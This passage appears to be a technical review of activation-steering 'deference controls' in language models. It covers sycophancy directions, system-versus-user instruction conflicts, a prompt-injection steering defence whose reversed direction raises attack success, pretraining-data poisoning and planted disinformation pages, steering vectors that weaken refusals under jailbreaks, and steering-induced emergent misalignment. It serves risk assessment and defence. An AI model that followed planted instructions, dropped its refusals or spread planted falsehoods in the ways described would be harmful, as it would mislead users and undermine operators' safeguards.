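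The researchers recorded the residual stream just before the second answer and looked for a direction that would predict whether the model was about to give in. They scored candidates by AUROC, the chance that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the cases used to make it, but only 0.53 on questions that weren't used to make it.

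With the full data, the best scores on left-out questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, both below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same procedure scored 1.000 at detecting whether the user had pushed back at all, so it can find a strong direction where one exists. Neither model was steered, so the result does not prove that steering would fail. It does give a reason to distrust any direction tested only on the examples used to build it.

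Model size may be part of the explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy directions that they could steer in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The point at which researchers read the activations also matters. Baez and colleagues read them at the end of the reply, when the model has already given in or held firm, which is easier to classify than a reply that has not begun.

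Steering along a direction may do little to change the two outcomes even if the direction separates them well. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained simple classifiers on Gemma-3-4B, and the best one on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate. But steering the residual stream along such directions had weak and erratic effects. Steering a few attention heads in the middle layers worked better, reducing the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B abandoned correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%, though in Gemma the rate fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%. So a lab that adds a sycophancy vector to the residual stream and sees no change has not shown that the model's sycophancy can't be changed.

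Aamir and Bin Adil also found that searching replies for the right answer undercounted how often models gave in by 18 to 24 percentage points. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the right answer even though the model has just abandoned it. This error would also affect tests of a deference control. The text search that Lou and colleagues used on passages would find both answers in that reply and count it for neither source. Tests with users need a human or machine judge to identify the model's final answer.

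The type of pressure that works best also differs between models. Qwen switched to a wrong answer more often after "Are you sure?" (49.7%) than after an emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama switched more often after the emotional appeal (52.4%) than after "Are you sure?" (37.8%). A test that uses only one kind of challenge could miss the kind a model is most vulnerable to.

### Rules with nobody to contradict them

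The most direct evidence on instructions comes from Lou and colleagues, who applied their factual vector to two rule-following tests, IFEval and FollowBench, without refitting it. The table compares these tests with RGB, in which the model should follow documents that contain deliberately false information. Each cell gives the score before and after steering towards context.

| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | RGB |
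|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% → 35.0% | 14.5% → 14.9% | 62% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.9% → 36.2% | 15.7% → 18.3% | 72% → 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.2% → 30.5% | 16.1% → 17.0% | 71% → 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.1% → 29.4% | 14.9% → 15.9% | 81% → 86% |

The vector probably has a small effect on following instructions. All eight rule-following scores rose, and Mistral gained 4.3 points on IFEval, which is less likely to be noise than Llama's gain of 1.4. Llama's gain, compared with 20 points on false documents, could be noise on its own, since each IFEval score has a margin of about one point and the random-split comparison scored 33.9%.

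No prompt contains conflicting instructions from different parties, so these tests cannot show whether the vector changes whose instructions the model follows. A vector that made the model follow every instruction in its context slightly more closely, including a planted one, would also raise these scores. A model may break a length limit because it can't count its own words, and more deference would not help with that.

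### Instructions of different rank

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the missing case, in which system and user instructions conflict. For example, the system prompt says to answer in English and the user asks for French. The model should follow the system prompt, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 6.8% of simple conflicts like this one.

Their method, V-Steer, acts on attention. Each attention head adds up contributions from the earlier text:

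o = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

Here o is the head's output, each v is a list of numbers the head takes from one token, and each w is the weight it gives that token. V-Steer finds the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first token of the reply. In those heads, it multiplies the v's of the system's instruction by a number above one and those of the user's by a number below one. In three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this raised obedience to the system from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system's message achieved at most 32%.

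The method makes a model give more weight to whichever text its user marks for strengthening. In another experiment, the user's message contained two conflicting instructions, one of which carried more social authority, such as a CEO's instruction against an intern's. To counter the models' bias towards authority, Zeng and colleagues strengthened the intern's instruction and weakened the CEO's. In the organisational version of this test, Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the higher authority fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

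V-Steer also lowered Llama's scores when the system and user instructions agreed. The average fell by only 2 points, but scores on two safety tests, which cover attempts to hijack the model and to extract protected information, fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. A control meant to protect the operator's instructions can therefore slightly weaken some of them even when the user's instructions don't conflict with them.

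### A defence that works in reverse

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a steering defence against prompt injection. Russinovich took the difference between a model's average activations when it obeyed an instruction planted in a document and when it resisted, which gives a direction in activation space. The defence subtracts this direction wherever the model is reading tool results, but not in user or system messages.

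Before accepting a direction, Russinovich tested it on attacks not used to make it. Subtracting the direction had to lower the model's obedience to planted instructions, and adding it had to raise that obedience, without the model breaking down in either case. The test needs to be strict because one candidate direction separated attacks cleanly but left the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get what the attacker wants, at about 30% with or without steering.

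In four models, Russinovich raised the attack success rate by adding the direction and lowered it by subtracting the direction. Adding it raised the rate from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% in GLM-4.5-Air. A fifth model, Gemma-4-31B, already obeyed every attack in this test, so its rate could not rise. Subtracting the direction as a defence cut success rates on new attacks from 21–100% to 0–17% across the five models. On a standard test of agents, the defended models kept 93% to 100% of their success at ordinary tasks.

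The agents could still use the information in the documents, so obeying a text and relying on it are at least partly separate in these models. The attacks that still worked support this. In one simulated bank, the most successful attack was a false line item on a bill. The user had asked the agent to pay the bill, so the agent only had to treat it as accurate. A control that raises deference to documents might make such attacks easier even if it doesn't affect obedience, but nobody has measured this.

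Russinovich published the directions and full settings for all five models. Anyone can use them to add a direction instead of subtracting it, and the paper reports how well that works. Its ethics statement defends the release of attack programs, saying that their techniques were already public and that withholding them would hinder scrutiny more than it would hinder attackers. The statement does not discuss the reversed directions.

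An outsider who can only plant text gains little from the released controls. When Russinovich gave a simulated attacker the exact direction and let it optimise its text against the defence, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. An operator also gains little, since it already sets its own model's instructions.

The people most at risk are honest operators who accidentally install a file with the wrong sign, which could happen because sign conventions differ between methods and between models. Publishers of a defensive control should therefore report its effect in both directions and define the sign by what the model does. They could also include a few harmless planted instructions so operators can check that obedience to them falls after installation.

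### Why a label does not settle what a control does

Names such as "context reliance" and "sycophancy" describe what a vector did at the settings its makers tried. They suggest that applying the vector more strongly would produce more of the same behaviour. This idea is part of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the distance along a concept's direction represents the concept's strength.

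Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples. In one, a single vector steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and one task was writing in a negative tone. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the result does not show that a difference of averages, like the vector of Lou and colleagues, has other hidden behaviours. He sees no reason to consider such averages more natural than trained vectors, but accepts that some directions may well be linear. A releaser who finds no side effects at the recommended strength still knows little about what the vector does at three times that strength, or when an operator adds a second vector for tone or safety.

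### A test list

The lab with the 8-billion-parameter model should run the following tests with the control off and then at several strengths in each direction. The strengths should include the recommended setting, half that setting, twice that setting, and the highest setting at which replies still make sense. If operators are likely to combine the control with other vectors, the lab should test those combinations too.

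| Form of deference | What to test | What counts as spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents | Questions paired with passages that have no bearing on them | More answers come from the passage |
| Users' factual claims | True and false versions of each claim, with no source given | Agreement with false claims changes; a similar change for true claims points to a general shift in agreement |
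| Users' objections | Several kinds of challenge, after both right and wrong answers | The model abandons more right answers, or keeps more wrong ones when the user is correct |
| Users' opinions | Both sides of each topic, in friendly and neutral wording | The model agrees with both sides more often, or less often |
| Operator against user | Harmless conflicting instructions, such as English against French | The user's instruction wins more often |
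| Planted instructions | Harmless orders inside documents and tool results | The model carries out more of them |
| Unopposed instructions | Rules from one source, as in IFEval | The model obeys fewer of them, or more |

A change should count as spillover if it is clearly larger than the changes from several random vectors of the same length and also appears on questions the lab did not use to make or tune the control. The lab should also report smaller changes, especially for planted instructions, because an attacker can try many times and may need only one success. If a model scores close to 0% or 100% on a test without the control, as Gemma-4-31B did, the lab needs harder or easier cases before it can conclude that nothing changed.

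## Judging the risk of disinformation

A deference control contains no false claims, so anyone using one for disinformation, meaning deliberate falsehoods, still has to supply the claims and reach people who will believe them. The risk depends on how hard those steps are and how much the control helps someone who has done both.

### From a control to a deceived reader

An operator can raise a model's deference to its context so that its chatbot repeats falsehoods. Suppose a herbal supplement shop runs a chatbot that answers from the shop's own pages, and one page falsely claims that a herb can replace blood-pressure tablets. To spread this claim with a deference control, the shop also needs a model whose activations it can change and customers who ask about the subject and trust the reply. The control helps the shop only when the model would otherwise have contradicted the page.

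An operator can also lower deference so that its chatbot ignores corrections. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a heater after the model was trained, and a customer pastes the recall notice into a retailer's chatbot. At low deference, the chatbot may keep calling the heater safe. The customer is again the victim, but the false claim must already be in the model's stored knowledge, because the facts changed after training, the training data was wrong, or someone trained the falsehood in.

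These two uses conflict. The published controls change a single number that covers the whole context, so they can't favour the operator's pages over a user's. If the supplement shop raises deference, its chatbot also defers more to a medical leaflet that a customer pastes in. Lowering deference to shut out the leaflet also weakens the effect of the shop's own false page. To make the chatbot favour only the shop's text, the shop would need a more selective method, such as a written instruction or V-Steer, which strengthens whichever text its user marks.

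An outsider can deceive both an honest operator and its users by planting false documents for the operator's high-deference system to retrieve. The outsider needs no access to the model, but the system has to retrieve a planted document in response to the right question, and any true documents retrieved with it may reduce its influence on the answer.

The closest test of this last route comes from Goyal and Daumé, who gave models passages on the right topic that didn't answer the question. For a question about the 1994 college basketball champions, for example, the passage named the 1996 champions. Such passages barely affected the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 49% of questions correctly with no passage and 46% with an irrelevant one. Steering towards context worked as intended on passages that contradicted the model, raising its use of them from 35% to between 52% and 57%, depending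 on the method. But it cut accuracy with irrelevant passages by 21 to 25 percentage points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy with irrelevant passages fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

The losses occurred even though some training examples were meant to preserve the model's stored answers. The result shows that a high-deference model becomes worse at judging whether a passage is relevant, which would help an outsider. But the irrelevant passages were not deliberate falsehoods, so the result does not measure how often such falsehoods would change the model's answers.

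### One score, two readings

Lou and colleagues present one result as an improvement, but it also measures how often a model repeats false claims planted in its context. In their version of the RGB test, the model receives up to three passages supporting a false answer to each of 100 questions, and it scores a point by giving that answer. Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62% to 82%. In one case, steering changed the model's answer about who won the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and in another it changed the answer about who won the 2018 World Cup from France to Germany.

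Rewarding these answers makes sense in a test of faithfulness to documents. A shop with a new price list, for example, needs a system that follows the list. But a propagandist who gets three articles into such a system would benefit from the same 20 extra answers.

A short calculation shows when the higher setting is worth having. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the document is right and the stored answer is wrong, and suppose that in all other conflicts the reverse is true. Suppose also that the model follows documents at the RGB rates whether or not they are right, and otherwise gives its stored answer. Out of 100 conflicts, the number of correct answers is then

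unsteered: 62p + 38(1 − p)

steered: 82p + 18(1 − p)

The difference is 40p − 20, where p is the share of conflicts in which the documents are right, so steering improves accuracy only if p is more than one half. If repeating a planted falsehood does nine times as much harm as missing a true update, steering does more good than harm only if p is more than 90%. Both thresholds would be the same for a control with a larger effect, because it would increase the benefit and the harm in the same proportion.

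A releaser can measure the 20 points, but only an operator can estimate p for its own documents. In the instructions for a high-deference setting, the releaser should therefore recommend it for collections that outsiders cannot add to, such as a company's checked price list, and warn against using it on the open web. The sign of the strength needs checking here too, because Lou and colleagues list the Biden and World Cup examples under positive strengths but define a positive strength as favouring stored knowledge.

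### Steering compared with more text

Someone who wants a model to believe a false claim can also give it more text that supports the claim. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats prompting and steering as two ways of changing the same belief, so it makes sense to compare them directly. Lou and colleagues provide figures for this comparison from tests of Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap, their main set of questions with altered passages, at four levels of what they call external-knowledge strength.

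| Context level | Context, unsteered | Context, steered towards it | Stored knowledge, unsteered | Stored knowledge, steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 55.5% | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 58.1% | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 53.6% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 47.9% |

The paper does not define the levels. The level 1 figures match its main results exactly, so level 1 is presumably the usual single passage. The higher levels may be repeated copies of that passage or several different passages that support the same answer. An operator could easily filter out eight identical copies, but eight differently worded articles would look like independent agreement.

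On either interpretation, adding text makes Llama more likely to follow a false passage than steering does. Moving from level 1 to level 2 has nearly the same effect as steering at level 1, and moving from level 1 to level 8 has about four times the effect of that steering. At levels 4 and 8, steering adds only about one point. An outsider can publish more text without access to activations, and an operator can paste it into the prompt.

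Steering towards stored knowledge, by contrast, becomes more useful as the text accumulates. It raises the rate of stored answers by 23 points at level 1 and by 31 points at level 8, where the rate nearly triples. In this model, the control is therefore more useful to someone defending against planted text than to someone planting it. The defence is incomplete, because even with steering, fewer than half of the answers at level 8 come from stored knowledge. It also works only when the stored answer is right, as it always is in this test set. The same strong effect would also help the retailer that wants its chatbot to ignore the recall notice.

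The gain towards context may be somewhat larger than the table suggests. When Lou and colleagues divided the questions into easy, medium and hard, steering reached at least 56.2% in every group, which is impossible if the groups make up the test set that scored 55.5% overall. The gains within the groups were 8 to 10 points, still well below the 24 points that Llama gained from moving to level 8.

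Steering might favour the attacker on Qwen3-8B, because it moved the model 19.3 points towards context and only 8.1 towards stored knowledge. This may be partly because the model started out using context less. The imbalance depends on where the vector is added as well as on the model. When Lou and colleagues added it earlier in the same layer, Qwen3-8B moved 14.4 points towards context and 15.9 towards stored knowledge.

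Lou and colleagues did not report Qwen's results at higher context levels, but they tested it on ParaConflict, where a full paragraph supports each false claim. Qwen followed the paragraph 95.8% of the time without steering, so steering towards context could add little. Steering towards stored knowledge raised the share of answers Qwen drew from that knowledge from 2.4% to only 27.4%, while the same procedure brought Llama to 83.9%. A well-written false article can therefore mislead Qwen without any steering, and steering towards stored knowledge protects Qwen much less than it protects Llama.

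A single document can mislead other models too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions, without steering them. Llama-3-8B matched the correct answer 81.6% of the time with no document, 93.9% with a helpful one, and 0.4% with one written to mislead. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were similarly vulnerable to misleading documents, although models resisted them better on questions about COVID-19. If a false document already misleads a model almost every time, increasing the model's deference can hardly make things worse.

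A lab judging its own control should repeat this comparison. It could give the model one, two, four and eight separately written false articles, with and without steering, then run the same test with true updates to outdated facts. The results would show whether the control gives an attacker anything that more articles would not, and how many corrections a low setting would block.

### Filtering what reaches the model

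If text is so powerful, an honest operator may do better to control the text than the model's deference to it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in chatbots that remember earlier conversations. A user's mistaken belief can return to the context as a stored memory, and the model may then agree with it. The experiment steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters towards or away from sycophancy and combined each setting with five ways of handling memories.

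One of these was a gate, a separate model that examined each memory alongside the current question and then kept the memory, dropped it, or rewrote it with a note, for example that it records a belief and not an established fact. Used without steering, the gate reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four models. Three other language models judged the answers, and the reduction was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.0% accuracy with the gate but only 13.5% with all memories removed, because many of the tasks depend on memories.

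When the models were steered towards sycophancy, the gate still reduced it compared with no defence, at every steering strength that left the models usable. Steering in the opposite direction added little to the gate's effect, lowering Llama's sycophancy from 35.8% to 31.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues did not compare their vector with random ones of the same length, so even that reduction might not be specific to sycophancy.

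The gate was much less effective when a memory conflicted with evidence in the same prompt. Three of the four models were still sycophantic in at least 80% of those cases. The vector in this study also came from examples of sycophancy, so the results may not apply to a control for deference to documents. A filter also protects users only if the operator chooses to use it, and the supplement shop would leave it out.

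Another defence reads the model's activations without changing them. In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) measured where a claim falls along a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and trained a small classifier on the result. On short political statements, this raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 57% with ordinary prompting to 79%. The method worked less well on claims whose labels depend on evidence from the web, and it would have the same problem with a planted story about last week's news. Each test used only 100 claims, so the accuracy figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

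### When the stored knowledge is false

Turning deference down protects users only if what the model learned in training is true, and outsiders may be able to influence what it learns as well. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that they could use public discussion features on other people's websites to plant text that developers then collect as training data. The study also introduces a way to estimate how much planted text would survive developers' filtering. A model that had absorbed such text would give the planted answer more often at a low-deference setting, even when a user supplied a correction.

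In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how such a model uses a falsehood it has learned. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on true versions. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the wrong capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

The researchers then tested the models in a game where a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. False training made the program pick the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than truthful training did, but it also caused other mistakes. With Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while picks of the planted city rose by only 10.3 points.

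Tests of deference controls mostly count direct answers, so they may be a poor guide to what a steered model does when a fact is one step in a larger task. An agent might repeat a planted price when asked but still make the right purchase, or state the right price and buy the wrong item. Nobody has tested a steered model on such tasks. Until someone does, a releaser's own tests should include some tasks in which the model has to act on a disputed fact.

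A second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 misleading passages, less than 2% of the total. The model then mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson.

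Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so an auditor who searched for the false number would have missed more than half of them. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the model learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when it appeared with the correct count of 24.

Training on false statements can also be hard to undo. In one version of the capitals experiment, false statements replaced the true ones in the training data. Further training on the truth made the models prefer the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program then picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With models that had received the same correction but no false training, it was right 88.4% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. The correction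 experiments used only one model. A steering vector is easier to reverse, because its effect ends when the operator removes it.

### Planted pages in deployed chatbots

Propagandists already get false claims into commercial chatbots by publishing them on the web. In 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated false stories in 181 of 570 replies, according to a report reposted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The stories came from 167 websites run by John Mark Dougan's Russian disinformation network, which used AI to write their content. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes another network, Pravda, whose roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that Pravda seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

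Web access has probably made planted pages more effective. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, found in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began to search the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Fewer refusals account for roughly half of the overall increase. The chatbots also made more errors when they answered, with the share of false replies rising from about 26% to 35%.

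Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that the problem continued in July. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. DeepSeek repeated a false figure from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Microsoft's Copilot cited one of a network of 13 fake news sites. But in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false claims from foreign states. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, but still pushed back more often than not.

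The auditors chose questions about false stories that were circulating, so these percentages don't show how often an ordinary user meets a falsehood. The audits also used different questions and chatbots, so differences between their results aren't reliable evidence of a trend. They do show that planting pages can work on commercial systems even when the planters can't change the models' activations.

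### Cheaper ways to make a chatbot mislead

A dishonest operator has simpler tools than a deference control. It can write the false claim into the chatbot's standing instructions, or tell the chatbot to ignore certain sources, as the line in Grok's instructions did. It can also have the chatbot avoid a subject. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

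Fine-tuning takes more work than a prompt, but it can put a particular story into the model, as the bushfire experiment did with 100 passages. It can also make a model defer more to its context in general. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes a 2025 method that trains a model mainly on passages that contradict its stored knowledge, so that it learns to rely on the documents it receives. The method aims to reduce invented answers, but it might also make the model more likely to accept the contents of a planted document. A lab that withheld its steering vector but released a model trained this way could therefore create much the same risk.

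A deference control still has three advantages over a prompt: it can work better, an operator can switch it on for selected questions, and it leaves no text for users to find. The last advantage matters most to a company that publishes its chatbot's instructions. Most other operators can keep theirs private, though a determined user can sometimes get a model to reveal them.

### No known campaign has used steering

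A search of research papers found no documented disinformation campaign that used activation steering. The search did not cover threat reports from AI companies and security firms, which may describe one.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that steering has not been used secretly. Auditors who can only send questions to a chatbot see the same false answer whether it comes from steering, a hidden prompt, fine-tuning or a planted page. If investigators had a 5% chance of recognising steering in any one campaign, there would be about a 60% chance that they missed it in every one of ten separate campaigns. To confirm a case, they would probably need the operator's code, a witness inside the company, or access to the running model.

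The disinformation campaigns that researchers have documented got false claims into chatbots through networks of websites, some of them filled with AI-written text. A public control over how far a model defers to its context would not have directly helped the organisers, because they did not run the chatbots. It would be more useful to a company that runs its own open-weight model and wants to mislead its own users, and outside audits are least able to identify that kind of misuse.

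## Judging the risk to refusals and other safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for scam emails. A deference control could weaken this safeguard by making the model comply too readily with users at a high setting, or more likely to ignore its operator's safety rules at a low one. It also changes the activations that carry the model's decision to refuse, so it might accidentally disrupt that decision at either setting.

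No known study has measured refusals while using a direction like those of Minder and colleagues or Lou and colleagues to steer a model between context and stored knowledge. The evidence that a deference control could weaken refusals therefore comes from other steering vectors, and a lab has to judge how closely its own control resembles them.

### The closest tests

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards one goal at a time, then tested them on many other behaviours, including how they handled harmful requests. One goal was to reduce "intrinsic hallucination", or contradicting the supplied text. Some passages used for this goal contradict common knowledge, and the model should follow them anyway, so the steering resembles turning deference up. Other passages are inconsistent or lack the answer, so the resulting vector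 is not purely a deference control.

Steering towards this goal left Llama-3.1-8B "partially jailbroken", meaning it answered some harmful requests it would normally refuse. It also became more biased and did worse on moral questions. This happened even with conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target questions. Some harmful requests must therefore have met this condition too.

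In their standard experiments, Siu and colleagues also rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. They left this filter out of the conditional experiments. In a third set of experiments, with neither the filter nor the condition, the side effects often more than doubled. A releaser could use the same filter as a quick first check.

The overall measure of side effects in this study can hide a change in refusals. It is

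side effects = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average covers every test outside the target goal. If one score out of ten moves by 30 points and the rest stay still, the result is √(900 ÷ 10), or about 9.5 points. Ten scores that each moved by 9.5 points would give the same result, whether they rose or fell. A releaser should therefore report refusals separately.

Goyal and Daumé steered a model along a direction between relying on context and relying on stored knowledge, but they tested this on misleading passages, not harmful requests. They tested refusals with a second set of vectors, meant to reduce over-refusal. An over-refusing model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To protect proper refusals, they included harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples used to make or tune these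 vectors.

Goyal and Daumé found that steering mostly preserved safe responses to plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 97% of these requests without steering and to between 87% and 98% with it, depending on which of five steering methods they used. They then added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Llama's safe responses fell from 55% without steering to between 25% and 36% with it, and the other three models lost between 5 and 18 percentage points.

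Their explanation is that a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, so its activations resemble those of a harmless one. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer the disguised one. Vectors against over-refusal are more closely related to refusal than a deference control is, so these losses may overstate the risk from a deference control. But a lab that tested only plainly worded requests would have missed most of the damage.

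### Vectors with harmless purposes

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied honest developers who steer their own models to make them more useful. The attacker can only send messages and can't see or change the steering vector. One vector, made from 100 harmless instructions, was meant to reduce needless refusals. With it, Llama-3-8B answered 38.5% of 400 harmful requests, up from 2%. The increase is large but unsurprising, because the vector works against refusal.

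A second vector made models reply in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. This one is a better comparison for a deference control, because its purpose has nothing to do with safety and its construction is similar. Xiong and colleagues subtracted the average activations without a formatting instruction from the average with one, much as Lou and colleagues did with passages. They then applied the direction, u, with the formula

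h′ = h + (z − u·h)u = h − (u·h)u + zu

where z is the average position along u of prompts that include the instruction. The right-hand side is the replacement formula that Minder and colleagues use for their knob, with z as the setting.

The JSON vector raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered from 0% to 11.5%, or 46 of the 400. It also helped attackers who used a program to rewrite refused requests. One such program succeeded on 77% of requests without steering and 88.75% with it. Two others gained 4 and 6 points, but Xiong and colleagues tested those on only 50 requests, so the gains are two and three extra successes. A version of *Steering Externalities* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML reports that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safeguards.

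A vector may not need any meaning to weaken a model's refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to models that had refused all 100 harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. At strengths chosen to leave general knowledge nearly intact, compliance averaged 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

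Steering Llama with each of 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder did comparable damage. In a test with a single harmful request, the features raised compliance 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did. Across the full set of requests, 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one refusal. The most damaging feature, which represents modal verbs such as "might", broke 35 refusals. Another feature, for "brand identity", broke refusals through Goodfire's public steering service at its default settings.

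These results suggest that a deference vector could weaken refusals even if it had no specific connection to them. But the random vectors were large compared with the activations they altered, so a control that works with a small vector may do less harm.

### One control, two directions

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without jailbreaks, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple jailbreaks already published by other researchers, it often changed the rate by more than 30 points, ranging from a fall of 50 to a rise of 57.

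Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the attack success rate. Siu and colleagues found that steering models to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic. A lab that finds its deference control increases sycophancy should therefore expect it to affect refusals too.

When Li and colleagues reversed the vectors, the effects roughly reversed too. This matters for a deference control because people will turn it both ways. If one end of the scale strengthens refusals, the other probably weakens them.

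Stronger refusals can also extend to harmless requests. A vector towards opposing LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate but made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Someone who measured only attack success would have recorded this as an improvement in safety.

### Harm that spreads to other subjects

Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful example can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, showed that a steering vector can do the same. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples of insecure code, made a vector from the resulting change in its activations, and added the vector to the original model. The original model gave almost no coherent harmful answers before steering, but the steered model gave them in all 16 categories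 of harmful request, and at a higher overall rate than the model trained on insecure code.

Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made the model more harmful. All of these vectors came from harmful examples, so the result does not show that a vector made from factual passages would behave this way. It does suggest that if a lab makes its control by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, the vector may pick up anything else the training changed. Minder and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, but they compared two prompts within the fine-tuned model, which should cancel out most changes that affect both prompts.

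### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute their results to overlap between steering vectors and the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that helps determine whether a model declines a harmful request. Researchers estimate this direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding a steering vector that points partly against it also makes the model less likely to refuse.

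Suppose that the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and that a deference vector is v = (1, −2). The overlap is

v·r = 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1

Each unit of steering strength therefore moves the model one unit away from refusal. To repair the vector, Li and colleagues subtract the part that lies along r:

v′ = v − (v·r)r = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The repaired vector has no overlap, since 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. Its length is 2, compared with about 2.24 before, so most of the original push remains. The lab would have to measure again whether it still controls deference equally well.

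For a control that replaces a position, the lab would have to remove the overlap from the direction u, rescale the result to length one, and then take the extra step of finding new settings, because a prompt has a different position along the new direction.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on attack success. They then repaired the vectors and measured how much of the effect remained. The table gives their results for one of the two jailbreaks. The last two columns show the average absolute change in attack success.

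| Model | Correlation between overlap and effect on attack success | Average change, original vectors | Average change, repaired vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Qwen 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 points | 10.2 points |

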